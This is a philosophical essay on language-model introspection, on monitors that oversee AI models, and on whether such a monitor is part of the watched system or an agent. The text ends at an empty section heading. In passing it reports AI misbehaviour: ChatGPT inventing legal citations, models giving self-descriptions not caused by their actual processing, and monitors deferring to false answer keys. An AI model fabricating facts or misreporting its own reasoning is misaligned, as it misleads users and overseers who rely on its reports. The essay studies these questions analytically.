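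Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the task harder by injecting a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text. The model had to identify the place or answer "none", and the researchers scored only the first thing it produced, so it couldn't draw on its own earlier words. Three models found the right place 44%, 54% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% by guessing among the ten. These figures cover only concepts that the researchers had selected because models located them well. The models were less reliable when no concept had been injected. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" between 13% and 97% of the time, depending on how the researchers labelled the places.

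Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between places in a text. A group of 32 heads influences whether the model reports a change, and one or two later heads help select the place it names. The researchers gave the 32 heads values from an injection at one place and the later heads values from an injection at another. The model named the place from the later heads' values about 40% of the time and the place from the 32 heads' values less than 5% of the time.

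These results make the simplest version of the threshold rule unlikely. Random changes of the same size as a concept's pattern led to below-chance accuracy, so the models weren't just measuring the size of a change. They also couldn't have located the change from a vague sense that something was odd. But attention heads also find the place that stands out in ordinary text, and the gates that Macar and colleagues found respond to how far activations have moved from normal, so a sceptic can describe the whole mechanism as a more elaborate threshold rule.

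Zou and colleagues reject this contrast. They count noticing an internal change as introspection if the change causes the report, the model doesn't infer the change from its own output, and the report isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. By that standard, the models sometimes introspect. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a state that is about another state, and so far nobody has clearly shown one.

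Some results suggest that the mechanism does more than respond to researchers' tampering. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), the components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals that arise in its own processing. A state that represented "my processing is abnormal" would need this sort of generality, because it would have to respond to more than one kind of abnormality.

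In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked at whether a report and the behaviour it describes have a common cause. They trained a model, Qwen3-32B, to choose between products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden, random weights for five qualities such as price and noise, so the model couldn't guess the weights from common sense. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its descriptions of its own weighting correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself.

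Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 models that described themselves accurately with 32 that described themselves inaccurately but made equally good choices. For each model, they measured how far the same internal components contributed to both choosing and reporting. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the accurate models with low scores may be "correct confabulators", whose self-descriptions are accurate but not caused by the process they describe. The shoppers' explanations could have been like this too if they had happened to be true.

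| Study | Privileged access | Second-order representation |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey's concept injection | Met, since the text gives no sign of an injection | Not shown, since detecting anything unusual would be enough |
| Li and colleagues | Not shown, since the models could have used the meaning of the text | Not shown |
| Aoki and colleagues | Required by the test, but control was small and inconsistent | Not shown, and success wouldn't have shown it |
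| Macar and colleagues | Met | Open, since the gates may only register departures from normal |
| Zou and colleagues | Met | Open, though size alone can't explain the results |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Met relative to someone who sees a single conversation | Not shown, since the model may recall a stored fact about its preferences |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The evidence for second-order representation is weaker.

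### What the example monitor knows about itself

The example monitor at stage 5 has nearly the opposite profile. Its tally of 50 false alarms in 990 sound steps gives a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. A clerk with the list of alarms and the checked outcomes would get the same figure, so the monitor has no privileged access to its own error rate.

The monitor's tally of false alarms is a fairly good candidate for a second-order representation. If an alarm represents a step as faulty, the tally counts how many of those representations were wrong. The tally can also be wrong, for instance if a broken test labels faulty steps as sound. And the monitor uses the tally as information about its own judgements, because a high tally raises the threshold for an alarm. The rule that prints "my activations were altered" does not use its message in any comparable way.

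There are two reasons to hesitate before saying that the tally represents the monitor's own states. First, an engineer decided what the tally would count, so a philosopher who requires non-derived content will say that the tally is about false alarms only for the engineer. Second, nothing in the tally marks the alarms as the monitor's own. If someone swapped in another monitor's log, the counting version would adjust its own threshold to correct the other monitor's mistakes.

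The language-model version could notice such a swap, perhaps because the written reasons didn't sound like its own. But it learns about its mistakes from the same log the clerk uses. If it writes that it flags too many long steps, it may just be giving a plausible explanation, as the shoppers did. It would have privileged access only if its account drew on something missing from the log. The oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested had such information in their internal probabilities. Even then, a system can use such a signal without representing it as a signal about itself, as the program that judged dot patterns did.

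All this assumes that self-knowledge requires a special way of looking inward. On the inferential view, which Carruthers developed in a 2011 book, people learn about most of their own thoughts the way they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour, circumstances and whatever they can sense. They have more evidence about themselves because they are always present. The philosopher Alex Byrne gives a related account, in which a person answers the question "Do I believe it will rain?" by looking at the sky and considering whether it will rain, without needing to inspect her belief.

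The inferential view is less demanding because it doesn't require a dedicated inner sense. If it is right about people, a monitor can learn about itself by reading a log, and the clerk's equal success is no objection. The shoppers used the normal method and got a bad result. But the view doesn't remove the second condition altogether. On Carruthers's account, someone who infers that she is jealous still has a thought about a mental state, and needs some concept of jealousy to have it. The language-model version might meet that requirement when it concludes that it misjudged a step. The counting version has a number that stands for its errors but no concept of a judgement, so it meets the requirement only if a number is enough.

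Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential standard is easier to satisfy, and criticize only the claim that models can inspect their hidden states. The difference between inference and inspection mostly doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a monitor's account of itself is accurate. It matters more when nobody can check the outcomes, because a monitor that only interprets its record then has no record to use.

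### An experiment that would separate the two readings

The dispute about language models is whether a component such as a gate represents the model's processing or merely responds to unusual activations. Asking the model to detect more injections won't settle it, since both readings predict success. Settling it requires an experiment in which the two readings predict different results.

A model could notice an injection by rereading what it has written. To prevent this, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes making the injection so weak that the model's output doesn't measurably change. If the model still detects it, odd wording can't be the reason. But a sensitive threshold rule would pass this test too, so researchers would also have to separate the size of a disturbance from its effects.

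Suppose researchers test the model on arithmetic problems. They first establish which disturbances to its activations spoil its answers and which are harmless, then apply them in some trials. Before the model writes anything, they ask it how reliable its answer will be. They also find a component that seems to control this report and switch it on when nothing is wrong.

| Trial | If the component only responds to unusual activity | If it represents the model's processing as unreliable |
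|---|---|---|
| Large but harmless disturbance | Strong response | Little response |
| Small disturbance that spoils the answer | Little response | Strong response |
| Component switched on when nothing is wrong | The model's report changes and little else does | The model also checks its work, hedges or asks for help |

The disturbances should include kinds absent from the model's training, and some should come from strange prompts instead of tampering. Otherwise the component might only have learned a few telltale patterns. Researchers should also switch the component off and check whether the model can still do arithmetic but no longer track its own reliability. If so, the component is separate from the processing it monitors. These tests build on those of Singh and colleagues, who suggest checking whether a state generalises as its supposed content should, whether other processes use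 it as information about the model's processing, and whether it tracks that content instead of a cue that usually accompanies it.

A negative result would be less informative, because a model could represent its processing as unusual without representing it as unreliable, and researchers would need another version of the test to detect that. A positive result wouldn't satisfy everyone, since philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation, but the threshold rule would explain little of it.

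An engineer could run the same experiment on the example monitor by secretly corrupting the weights behind its score and withholding the checked outcomes. The counting version would not react, because its tally changes only when outcomes arrive. If the language-model version lowered its confidence in its alarms from the first corrupted score, and did so only when the corruption had made them worse, it would be responding to something about its own judgements that no one could find in the log.

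## Whether the monitor and the watched system form one system

The language-model version could notice damage to itself only if its weights are part of it. An engineer might instead describe the same machine as two devices, one that scores steps and another that reads the scores and sets the threshold. On that description, the second device would be noticing a fault in the first rather than in itself, even though the wiring and alarms would be the same.

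"Self-observation" and "self-correction" have no definite meaning until someone chooses a system boundary, which determines the parts that count as inside the system. When a monitor reads the model it watches, it is observing another system if the boundary includes only the monitor, but the reading is self-observation if the boundary includes both.

### What a system changes when it changes itself

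*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) applies this point to training, in which a program called an optimizer adjusts a language model's weights. The model alone doesn't modify itself, because the optimizer is outside it, but the system made up of both does. Counting them as one system changes the system under discussion but doesn't give the model a new ability.

Koch separates three things that "self-correction" runs together. A rule is any structure that governs what a system does, such as a network's weights. A mechanism changes rules, as an optimizer does. A criterion determines which changes count as improvements, like the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In simplified notation, a change to a rule *R* is

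*R*(*t* + 1) = *M*(*R*(*t*), *N*, *W*),

where *M* is the mechanism, *N* is the criterion and *W* is the relevant state of the world. For the counting version at stage 5, *R* is the alarm threshold, *M* is the routine that raises it by a fixed amount, *N* is the 2% limit and *W* includes the checked outcomes.

A system may change only a local rule, such as a threshold, or it may make a deeper change to the rules and mechanisms that control its local rules. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour until feedback shows that colour no longer works, and then have to find a new way of sorting. That is a deeper change than becoming slightly more inclined to put red cards on the left. A change to the system's criterion is deeper still. Koch knows of no uncontroversial AI example. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself,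 keeps selection criteria that came from outside.

A change at any depth is reflexive if the system's representation of what it is changing, or of how it is changing it, helps cause the change. Otherwise, the change is blind. Training can alter billions of weights blindly. A student who decides to stop guessing in exams makes a reflexive change, even though it affects only one habit.

| Stage of the example monitor | What changes | Depth | Blind or reflexive |
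|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raises alarms | Only its outputs | No rule changes | Neither |
| 2. Keeps a log | The contents of the log | No rule changes | Neither |
| 3. Checks alarms against outcomes | Its tally of mistakes | No rule changes | Neither |
| 4. Forecasts scores | The forecast | No rule changes | Neither |
| 5. Adjusts its threshold | The threshold | Local | Probably blind in the counting version, and reflexive in the other if its written argument affects the result |

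The counting version is a borderline case at stage 5 because recounting its log gives it a crude estimate of what its own rule does. Whether this estimate represents the rule depends on how strict the definition of representation is.

The language-model version could make a deeper change by adjusting how strongly it reacts to each mistake. Koch suggests testing for this with new tasks, because a change in how a system learns should affect many tasks, while a change to one threshold should not. The language-model version might even produce an argument that the limit should be 3%, because missed faults do more harm than false alarms. But that argument would rely on another standard, the total harm from mistakes. Koch holds that any definite judgement about a change needs some criterion that stays fixed during the judgement.

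The table is based on a boundary around the whole monitor. If the boundary contains only the part that raises alarms, the change at stage 5 comes from outside. If it also contains the people who check the steps, the system supplies its own outcomes. Koch asks researchers to state their boundary, which prevents confusion but doesn't settle which boundary to choose.

### Otto's notebook and the monitor's warnings

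Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a mind can extend beyond the skin. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes together, and they often turn a shape to find out whether it will fit. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. If a brain implant did the turning, Clark and Chalmers would count the turning as part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently.

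Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease whose notebook Adams and Aizawa refused to count as memory. Otto wants to visit a museum, so he looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook. If the notebook had listed 51st Street, he would have gone there instead, though nothing inside his head would have been different until he read it.

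Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook much like a memory. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he trusts that information automatically. He also consciously accepted the information in the past, though Clark and Chalmers doubt that a belief always requires this.

Suppose each of the example monitor's alarms goes straight to the watched model as a written warning, and the model always redoes the flagged step. The warnings are at least as available to the model as the notebook is to Otto, who can't read it in the shower. The model also accepts them automatically, so at the adjusted threshold it redoes almost two sound steps for every faulty one. A more careful model would check each warning before acting on it, but it would then be treating the warnings as people treat one another's opinions, rather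 than as they usually treat their own memories.

Otto's notebook is an imperfect comparison because it stores what he has already learned, while a warning gives the model new information. The Tetris button is a closer one. Clark and Chalmers say that removing the outside part of such a system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. If the watched model repairs every fault the monitor flags, 2 of the original 10 faults remain, compared with all 10 without the monitor. But cutting off the electricity would do far more damage, so a drop in performance isn't enough to show that the removed part belonged to the cognitive system. Clark and Chalmers also require the parts to govern behaviour together in the way cognition usually does.

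Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, found a further difficulty when they applied these ideas to a language model. In their system, "Digital Andy", a program searches 58 of Clark's publications for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Unlike Otto, who opens his own notebook, the model only receives what another program has fetched, so one could just as well call the model an extension of the program. The lead author concludes that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, though not all the authors agree about how important this problem is. A model that controlled when to search would avoid the problem.

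By that standard, a monitor that interrupts the watched model is not an extension of it, while one that the model consults when unsure could be. The standard seems too strict for monitoring. People notice a slip of the tongue without deciding to, and nobody concludes from this that the feeling of having made a mistake comes from outside the mind.

### Whether being connected makes something a part

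Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a parody of Clark's view, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is inferring that something is part of a thinker because it is closely connected to one. Nerve cells make a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. A warning that makes the watched model redo a step might likewise remain outside the model's reasoning. Adams and Aizawa would judge by the kind of processing inside the monitor, including whether it involves non-derived content.

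The pencil joke is a weak argument because a part of a thinking system need not think. A single nerve cell can't add either. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to miscommunication and denies that the objection undermines the extended mind thesis. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the thesis, both against this objection and the complaint that it lacks a mark of the cognitive.

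Clark and Chalmers can also say that their argument never rested on connection alone. Otto's notebook explains his walk to 53rd Street in the way that Inga's memory explains hers, and for a functionalist, playing that role is what makes something a belief. Anyone who thinks cognition needs more than the right role won't be persuaded. Adams and Aizawa are still right that connection alone doesn't make one thing part of another, so the monitor doesn't become part of the watched model merely because its warnings always arrive and the model always acts on them.

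In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they think the charge raises a real question about when cognition spreads across connected parts. They answer that it does so only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it represents. Suppose a false warning led the watched model to replace a sound step with a faulty one. On one reading of their condition, the combined system of monitor and model would have to treat this as its own mistake and correct it. At stage 5 the monitor can correct its threshold, but nothing in the combined system would detect that the original step should be restored.

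### A test based on working together

In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Rupert (2019) proposes that a cognitive system is a set of mechanisms that tend to contribute together to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Rupert thinks flexibility is central to intelligence, and that people are flexible because many mechanisms in the brain can work together in changing combinations. This test does not depend on where a mechanism is or whether anyone trusts it.

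To apply the test, a researcher takes every group of mechanisms that have contributed to such behaviour. For each kind of behaviour, she works out how likely some members of the group are to contribute when the rest do. She ranks these probabilities and looks for a natural gap between the high and the low ones. She then counts how often each mechanism appears above the gap, and looks for another gap in the counts. The mechanisms above that second gap make up the cognitive system. The calculation grows quickly. Four mechanisms, three for vision and one for movement, already yield fifty probabilities for the single task of avoiding obstacles.

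In an invented example, a watched model has four internal mechanisms, which all contribute to every step of ten kinds of task. The monitor checks every step, and the model goes ahead only if there is no alarm, so the monitor contributes even when it stays silent. If the monitor serves only this model, it contributes whenever a given mechanism does, and vice versa, so both conditional probabilities are 1. If it serves fifty equally busy models, it still contributes whenever the mechanism does. But the mechanism contributes to only one in fifty of the monitor's checks, so the probability that the mechanism contributes when the monitor does falls to 2%.

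The full test also uses larger groups, but pairs are enough to show the pattern. When the monitor serves one model on all ten kinds of task, it forms four pairs for each kind. Each pair has two high probabilities, so the monitor appears above the gap 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 times.

| What the monitor does | Times the monitor appears | Times each internal mechanism appears |
|---|---|---|
| Checks one model on all ten kinds of task | 80 | 80 |
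| Checks fifty models on all ten kinds of task | 40 | 70 |
| Checks one model on one kind of task | 8 | 62 |

Under Rupert's test, a monitor that checks everything one model does is as well integrated as the model's own mechanisms, so it belongs to the cognitive system. A monitor that checks only one kind of task is much less integrated, so the test excludes it, as it does most special-purpose tools.

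The shared monitor is harder to classify. Rupert discusses a similar case, the brain's executive control mechanisms, which keep people focused on what they are doing. These mechanisms are nearly always at work when someone writes, but writing is only a small part of what they do. Rupert expects them to pass the test anyway, because so many other mechanisms rarely work without them. A shared monitor might pass for the same reason, but it would not join the fifty models to one another, since they work on separate steps.

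The result also depends on whose behaviour the researcher counts, because Rupert's procedure starts from a particular subject. If the researcher counts only one model's steps, the monitor's work elsewhere is excluded and its total returns to 80. If the researcher counts the mechanisms of all fifty models, the monitor appears 2,000 times and each mechanism still appears only 70 times, which could leave the monitor alone above the gap. Researchers studying people can start from a body, but with fifty models and a shared monitor, the choice of subject largely determines the boundary.

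Rupert also argues that explanations often don't need extended cognitive systems. To explain how someone uses the tiles in Scrabble, a psychologist must already describe a cognitive system inside the player and how it interacts with the tiles. Adding that the player and the tiles form another cognitive system explains nothing more. This is a good reason to call a monitor a tool unless it and the watched model together pass the test that the player's own mechanisms pass.

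### Cockpits and committees

Other researchers start with the larger system. As an airliner slows to land, its crew must extend movable surfaces on the wings at the right speeds, or the wings may stop producing enough lift. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how MD-80 crews do this. They read the aircraft's weight from a display and find the matching card in a booklet. At 122,000 pounds, the card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the surfaces retracted, and 128 knots for landing with the flaps fully extended. The crew slide markers around the edge of each pilot's airspeed dial to the right speeds, and later check each other's settings.

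Hutchins argues that the cockpit remembers the speeds and has cognitive properties that cannot be reduced to those of the pilots. The pilots may remember the speeds too, but Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) say that even a complete theory of individual memory would not explain how the cockpit's memory works. Much of the cockpit's memory is visible, which makes it easier to study than a brain.

An engineer could study the monitor and the watched model in the same way, by following one fault through the score, the warning, the repaired step, the checked outcome and the new threshold. Together, the two might keep track of faults even if the model kept no record of them and the monitor couldn't do any of the tasks. As Rupert reports, Hutchins puts the boundary of a cognitive system where interaction drops off steeply. A monitor that exchanges signals with the model at every step would probably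 fall inside that boundary, while an engineer who reads a weekly summary would not. But Hutchins assumes that storing and transforming representations is enough for cognition. Someone who thinks cognition needs a conscious subject could accept his whole description and still conclude that it describes two separate thinkers using good equipment, rather than one cognitive system.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes groups that reach conclusions all their members reject. In one example, three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each thinks they should give it up only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can all bear the loss.

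| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The group unanimously rejects the sacrifice if it votes only on whether to make it, but accepts it if a chairperson takes a vote on each reason and derives the decision from the results. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgement on a proposition can't generally be a function of its members' judgements on that same proposition. Pettit thinks groups that put consistency ahead of their members' votes are subjects in their own right, though without any collective consciousness.

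This pattern needs at least three voters, so three monitors could produce it by voting, but one monitor and one watched model can't. Suppose each monitor would halt a task only if a fault is real, affects the answer and is beyond repair. A program that took the majority view on each point could halt a task that every monitor would have let continue, but it would need only a few lines of code. Pettit's case for group minds depends more on what groups do over time, when earlier decisions commit them to an answer that most members now dislike. A panel that kept to its past judgements, or revised them when they conflicted, would be closer to what he describes.

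### Four ways to count the systems

A monitor and the model it watches might be two cognitive systems or one. If they form a single system, some of its parts might still be cognitive by themselves.

| Outcome | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Two cognitive systems | Each passes tests of cognition alone, and each checks what the other tells it and sometimes rejects it |
| One cognitive system with a tool | Only the watched model passes alone, and it loses little except on particular tasks when the monitor is absent |
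| One joint system | Neither passes alone, but together they show a wide range of abilities that depend on both |
| A joint system with cognitive parts | Each passes alone, they contribute together across many tasks, and the pair keeps to judgements that neither part would have reached |

What counts as passing depends on one's view of cognition. An enactivist would ask whether the pair maintains itself, and connecting two systems that have no needs doesn't give either one needs. The table is most useful to functionalists, who can test what a combination does.

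One useful experiment is to replace the monitor with another that makes just as many mistakes, but on different steps. If the watched model immediately performs as well as before, the monitor is probably a replaceable tool or adviser. If performance falls and recovers only after the model and the new monitor adjust to each other, the model and the original monitor were more closely integrated. Needing time to adjust wouldn't by itself make the pair cognitive, since people also need time to get used to new glasses.

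When the example monitor sends its alarms to a person, it has no control over the watched model, so there is little reason to count the two as one system. There is more reason to count the monitor and the person who answers its alarms as one. If the warnings go to the model instead, the counting version is a tool when it checks one kind of task, but by Rupert's test it could be part of a joint system when it checks everything the model does. For someone who thinks language models are cognitive, the language-model version could be either a second thinker or a cognitive part of a larger thinker, depending largely on whether the watched model weighs the warnings or simply acts on them.

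An engineer could test whether the watched model had learned to correct itself by switching off the monitor after months of joint work. If the model still caught the same faults, it had learned to do so, perhaps because someone had trained it on the monitor's warnings. If all 10 faults in 1,000 steps came back, only the model and monitor together had been self-correcting.

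## Whether a self-observing system is an agent

The example monitor raises its threshold when it detects that too many of its alarms are false. In doing so it seems to act, whereas a falling stone only has something happen to it. If an agent is just a system that acts towards goals, the monitor may qualify, but philosophers usually require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of action accept that people typically have reasons for what they do intentionally. On the simplest account, a desire and a belief together cause the action, as when a woman opens the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside.

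Some philosophers think this account leaves out the woman, because her desire and belief move her arm and it isn't clear what she contributes. J. David Velleman called this the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". *Agency and Alienation* rejects this search, arguing that an agent is someone with a place in the world, not an item among mental states. Velleman, Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard look instead at how a creature relates to its own motives. If they are right, full agency involves self-observation, and a monitor that watches itself has at least one of its ingredients.

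### Taking a stand on one's own motives

In 1971 Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both want the drug. One of them also wants to be free of the craving, and when he gives in he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The other has never cared which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called him a wanton because he lacks second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire should move him to act. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) draws on Frankfurt's claim that such volitions are essential to being a person.

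Korsgaard begins with the ability to step back from an urge. An angry man who feels an urge to shout can notice it and ask whether it gives him a reason to shout. A dog can't ask this, so its urges determine what it does. Korsgaard argues that by accepting some urges and rejecting others according to principles, a person makes his actions his own.

Velleman's version is the most useful for judging a machine, because it describes a mechanism. In *Practical Reflection*, Velleman (1989) imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why she is doing so. Nothing blocks her way, but she stops until she remembers. He infers that people want to know what they are doing while they do it. The easiest way to satisfy this desire is to do things they already expect of themselves and can explain.

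In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman argues that nobody could act for reasons unless action had an aim of its own, something that counts as success whatever else a person is after. He thinks this aim is to make sense to oneself. Suppose a woman forgets why she is out walking, then remembers that it is her mother's birthday and that she was on her way to a florist. Walking on now makes sense to her, so on this view the birthday is a reason to walk on. She can step back from her hunger or her ambition, but not from the wish to understand what she is doing, because that wish makes her step back. This is why Velleman thinks the wish can play the part of the agent. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he adds in a later book that people who want to understand themselves do better if others can understand them too, which gives them a reason to share a way of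 life.

A person's picture of himself can help make itself true. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) gives the example of a man who is interested in jazz partly because he thinks of himself as interested in it. Velleman compares such a picture to a photograph in an album that shows the person as one among others. It is a picture of himself because it has, in effect, "This is me" written on the back.

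Dennett imagined a robot that writes the story of its own life. In an essay in *Self to Self*, Velleman argues that if the robot also tended to do what it had written it would do next, the story would help to govern its life, and the self in the story would be more than a fiction.

The language-model version of the monitor could do something similar. Suppose it writes in its log that it flags only clear errors of inference, rereads this at every step, and scores accordingly. If replacing the sentence with "I flag anything that looks rushed" changed the alarms, the monitor's description of itself would be guiding its behavior. Velleman would also require the monitor to treat a mismatch between its description and its alarms as a problem, and to change one or the other to remove it. This might not make it a better monitor, because one that had described itself as cautious might ignore a real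 fault to stay consistent with that description.

### Whether self-observation creates an agent or changes one

A woman who wakes up paralysed can observe herself but can't do anything, so self-observation alone is not enough for agency. None of the three philosophers says it is. The question is whether self-observation makes a system act when it otherwise would not.

Frankfurt seems to think that a system can be an agent without reviewing its own motives. A wanton, in his sense, acts on its desires, as he thought animals and small children do, and lacks only a preference about which desire it acts on. In 1978 he pointed out that a spider walking across the floor is doing something, whereas a spider whose legs a boy moves with strings is not, even if the legs move in the same way. The difference is that the first spider guides its own movements, though nobody supposes that it reviews its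 motives. Frankfurt similarly objected that the desire-and-belief account of action ignores the agent's guidance while the action is under way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*.

Korsgaard also grants that animals act, with instinct serving the role that principles serve in people. Velleman distinguishes purposeful activity from full action, which he reserves for creatures that want to make sense to themselves. But his mechanism requires other motives. The woman on Fifth Avenue must want to buy flowers, or something else, before an interest in self-understanding can favour one course over another. All three accounts explain how a creature with motives comes to govern itself, but leave open how anything comes to have motives.

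Unlike the paralysed woman, the example monitor at stage 5 has control as well as self-observation, but it is still unclear what motives it could endorse or reject. The counting version has at most one goal and cannot question whether to pursue it. The language-model version could look much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested tended to follow an answer key even when it was false. A monitor with this habit might notice it in its log, write that it should judge the reasoning and ignore the key, and then follow the key again. The likeness would be evidence of agency only if the monitor's tendency to follow the key and its apparent wish to resist it were both desires.

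Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that a system can have memory, planning, goals and feedback and still not be an agent, because agency depends on how the parts are organised. Ferreira requires perception, standing commitments, limits on what the system may do, feedback, and some way of weighing what matters in the present situation. For example, an assistant may receive an urgent warning from work, a health alert and a burst of family messages within a few minutes. It may register all three correctly and still fail by interrupting its user three times. The counting version does no such weighing, so a score of 0.91 sets off an alarm whether the task is trivial or is about to delete a company's records. The language-model version could hold back a minor alarm or raise a serious one early, and Ferreira would give this more weight than any amount of self-description.

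### Boundaries, sources of action and norms

*Defining Agency* (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, starts instead with what a system needs in order to act at all, and sets three conditions. An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. It must be the source of what it does. And it must have norms of its own by which its activity can succeed or fail. Raising alarms and changing its threshold are the only things the example monitor does that could count as actions.

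A cell creates its own boundary by building a membrane, whereas the monitor has only the boundary its engineer gives it. The monitor therefore doesn't meet the first condition if that condition is read as requiring a system to create its own boundary.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the source of action by contrasting a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. The energy and impulse for the wall's fall came from the ball and its operator. An alarm is closer to the wall, because a high score triggers it. A change of threshold is closer to the bird, because two monitors that received the same score today could respond differently depending on their own past alarms, and each change alters how later scores affect the monitor. This holds even though outcomes from outside trigger the change, since sights and smells trigger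 most of what animals do. The monitor's small range of actions also matters little, since *E. coli* can only run and tumble.

The monitor clearly fails the third condition, because its 2% limit is the engineer's standard. Ferreira disagrees that this matters, and counts a system as an autonomous agent even if its goals came from outside, provided nobody keeps authority over how it pursues them. But an employee can make a manager's target her own only because she cares about other things, and the monitor has no other concerns to connect the 2% limit to.

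López-Díaz and Gershenson think that Barandiaran and colleagues require too little for agency. They place the 2009 account among those that identify agency with robust pursuit of a goal, and object that flames, hurricanes and thermostats also return to a preferred state. This objection seems unfair, because the 2009 account requires a system's norms to be its own. Their own proposal is more useful. They reserve "agency" for systems that maintain themselves and also change how they interact with their surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. The monitor does not use its forecasts, so it would fail this test even if it maintained itself.

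### Whether an optimising system can respond to norms

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that no system whose every step comes from optimisation can be an agent, and that this excludes language models trained on human feedback. If the argument is sound, such a model is not an agent, however well it observes itself.

Sarma starts from the premise that a system is an agent only if norms can govern it. Unlike a rule, which forbids a particular thing such as printing a certain word, a norm such as "don't assert what you have no evidence for" also covers situations that nobody thought to list. The next premise is that norms can govern a system if and only if it has two capacities. It must treat some limits as absolute, so that no benefit can justify a violation, and it must be able to halt when it is about to cross one. The halt has to work more like the pain that makes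 a person pull their hand off a hot stove than like further reasoning. A system whose reasoning has gone wrong can't rely on that reasoning to detect the error, and a second reasoner added to check the first would need a third to check it.

The last premise is that an optimising system lacks both capacities. Training with human feedback combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, Sarma says, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Since the system always produces the best-scoring output available, it never stops but only moves on to the next-best option.

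The premise about optimisation is the weakest. Training adjusts a model's weights to raise a score, but a deployed model just runs those weights, usually without calculating the score or searching for the output that would maximise it. Sarma uses the same distinction to exempt human beings from the argument. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet the mechanisms it produced follow their own logic and can override the pursuit of reward. The same may be true of the mechanisms that training produces. The mathematics of training doesn't settle whether any of them works as an absolute limit, so that has to be tested by experiment.

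Using a single score also doesn't make everything tradeable. In Sarma's example, if satisfaction could never add more than 10 points, no amount of it would make up for a loss of accuracy. An optimiser can also work within a fixed limit. An engineer could have the example monitor search for the threshold that catches the most faults while keeping false alarms under 2%. The monitor would then reject a threshold with a 2.1% false alarm rate, however many extra faults it caught. Sarma replies that a limit imposed from outside is management, not self-government. That may be right, but Barandiaran and colleagues would make the same objection, and it would apply equally to a machine that optimised nothing.

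The requirement to halt raises a different difficulty. Sarma compares it to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its program hangs, without any input from the program. But a fuse also stops the current at a fixed limit, doesn't trade that limit against anything else, and doesn't reason. To exclude the fuse, Sarma can say that it responds to a quantity and not to a norm. However, norms apply to situations that nobody has listed, and it is hard to see how a system could recognise a violation in an unfamiliar situation without some reasoning. Perhaps people learn to see violations at a glance, as a good editor sees a bad sentence. If so, a trained network might learn to do this too.

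Sarma also points to failures of existing models, including *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court case in which lawyers filed citations that ChatGPT had invented and then vouched for. Such failures are good evidence that a model didn't respect a norm on that occasion. But people constantly break norms too, and Sarma says they keep the capacity to respect norms even when they don't use it. Sarma also says that no outside observation could establish that a system has this capacity. If so, no record of good behaviour could count in favour of a machine, and the failures are weaker evidence against one than they seem.

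### Changing what an action does

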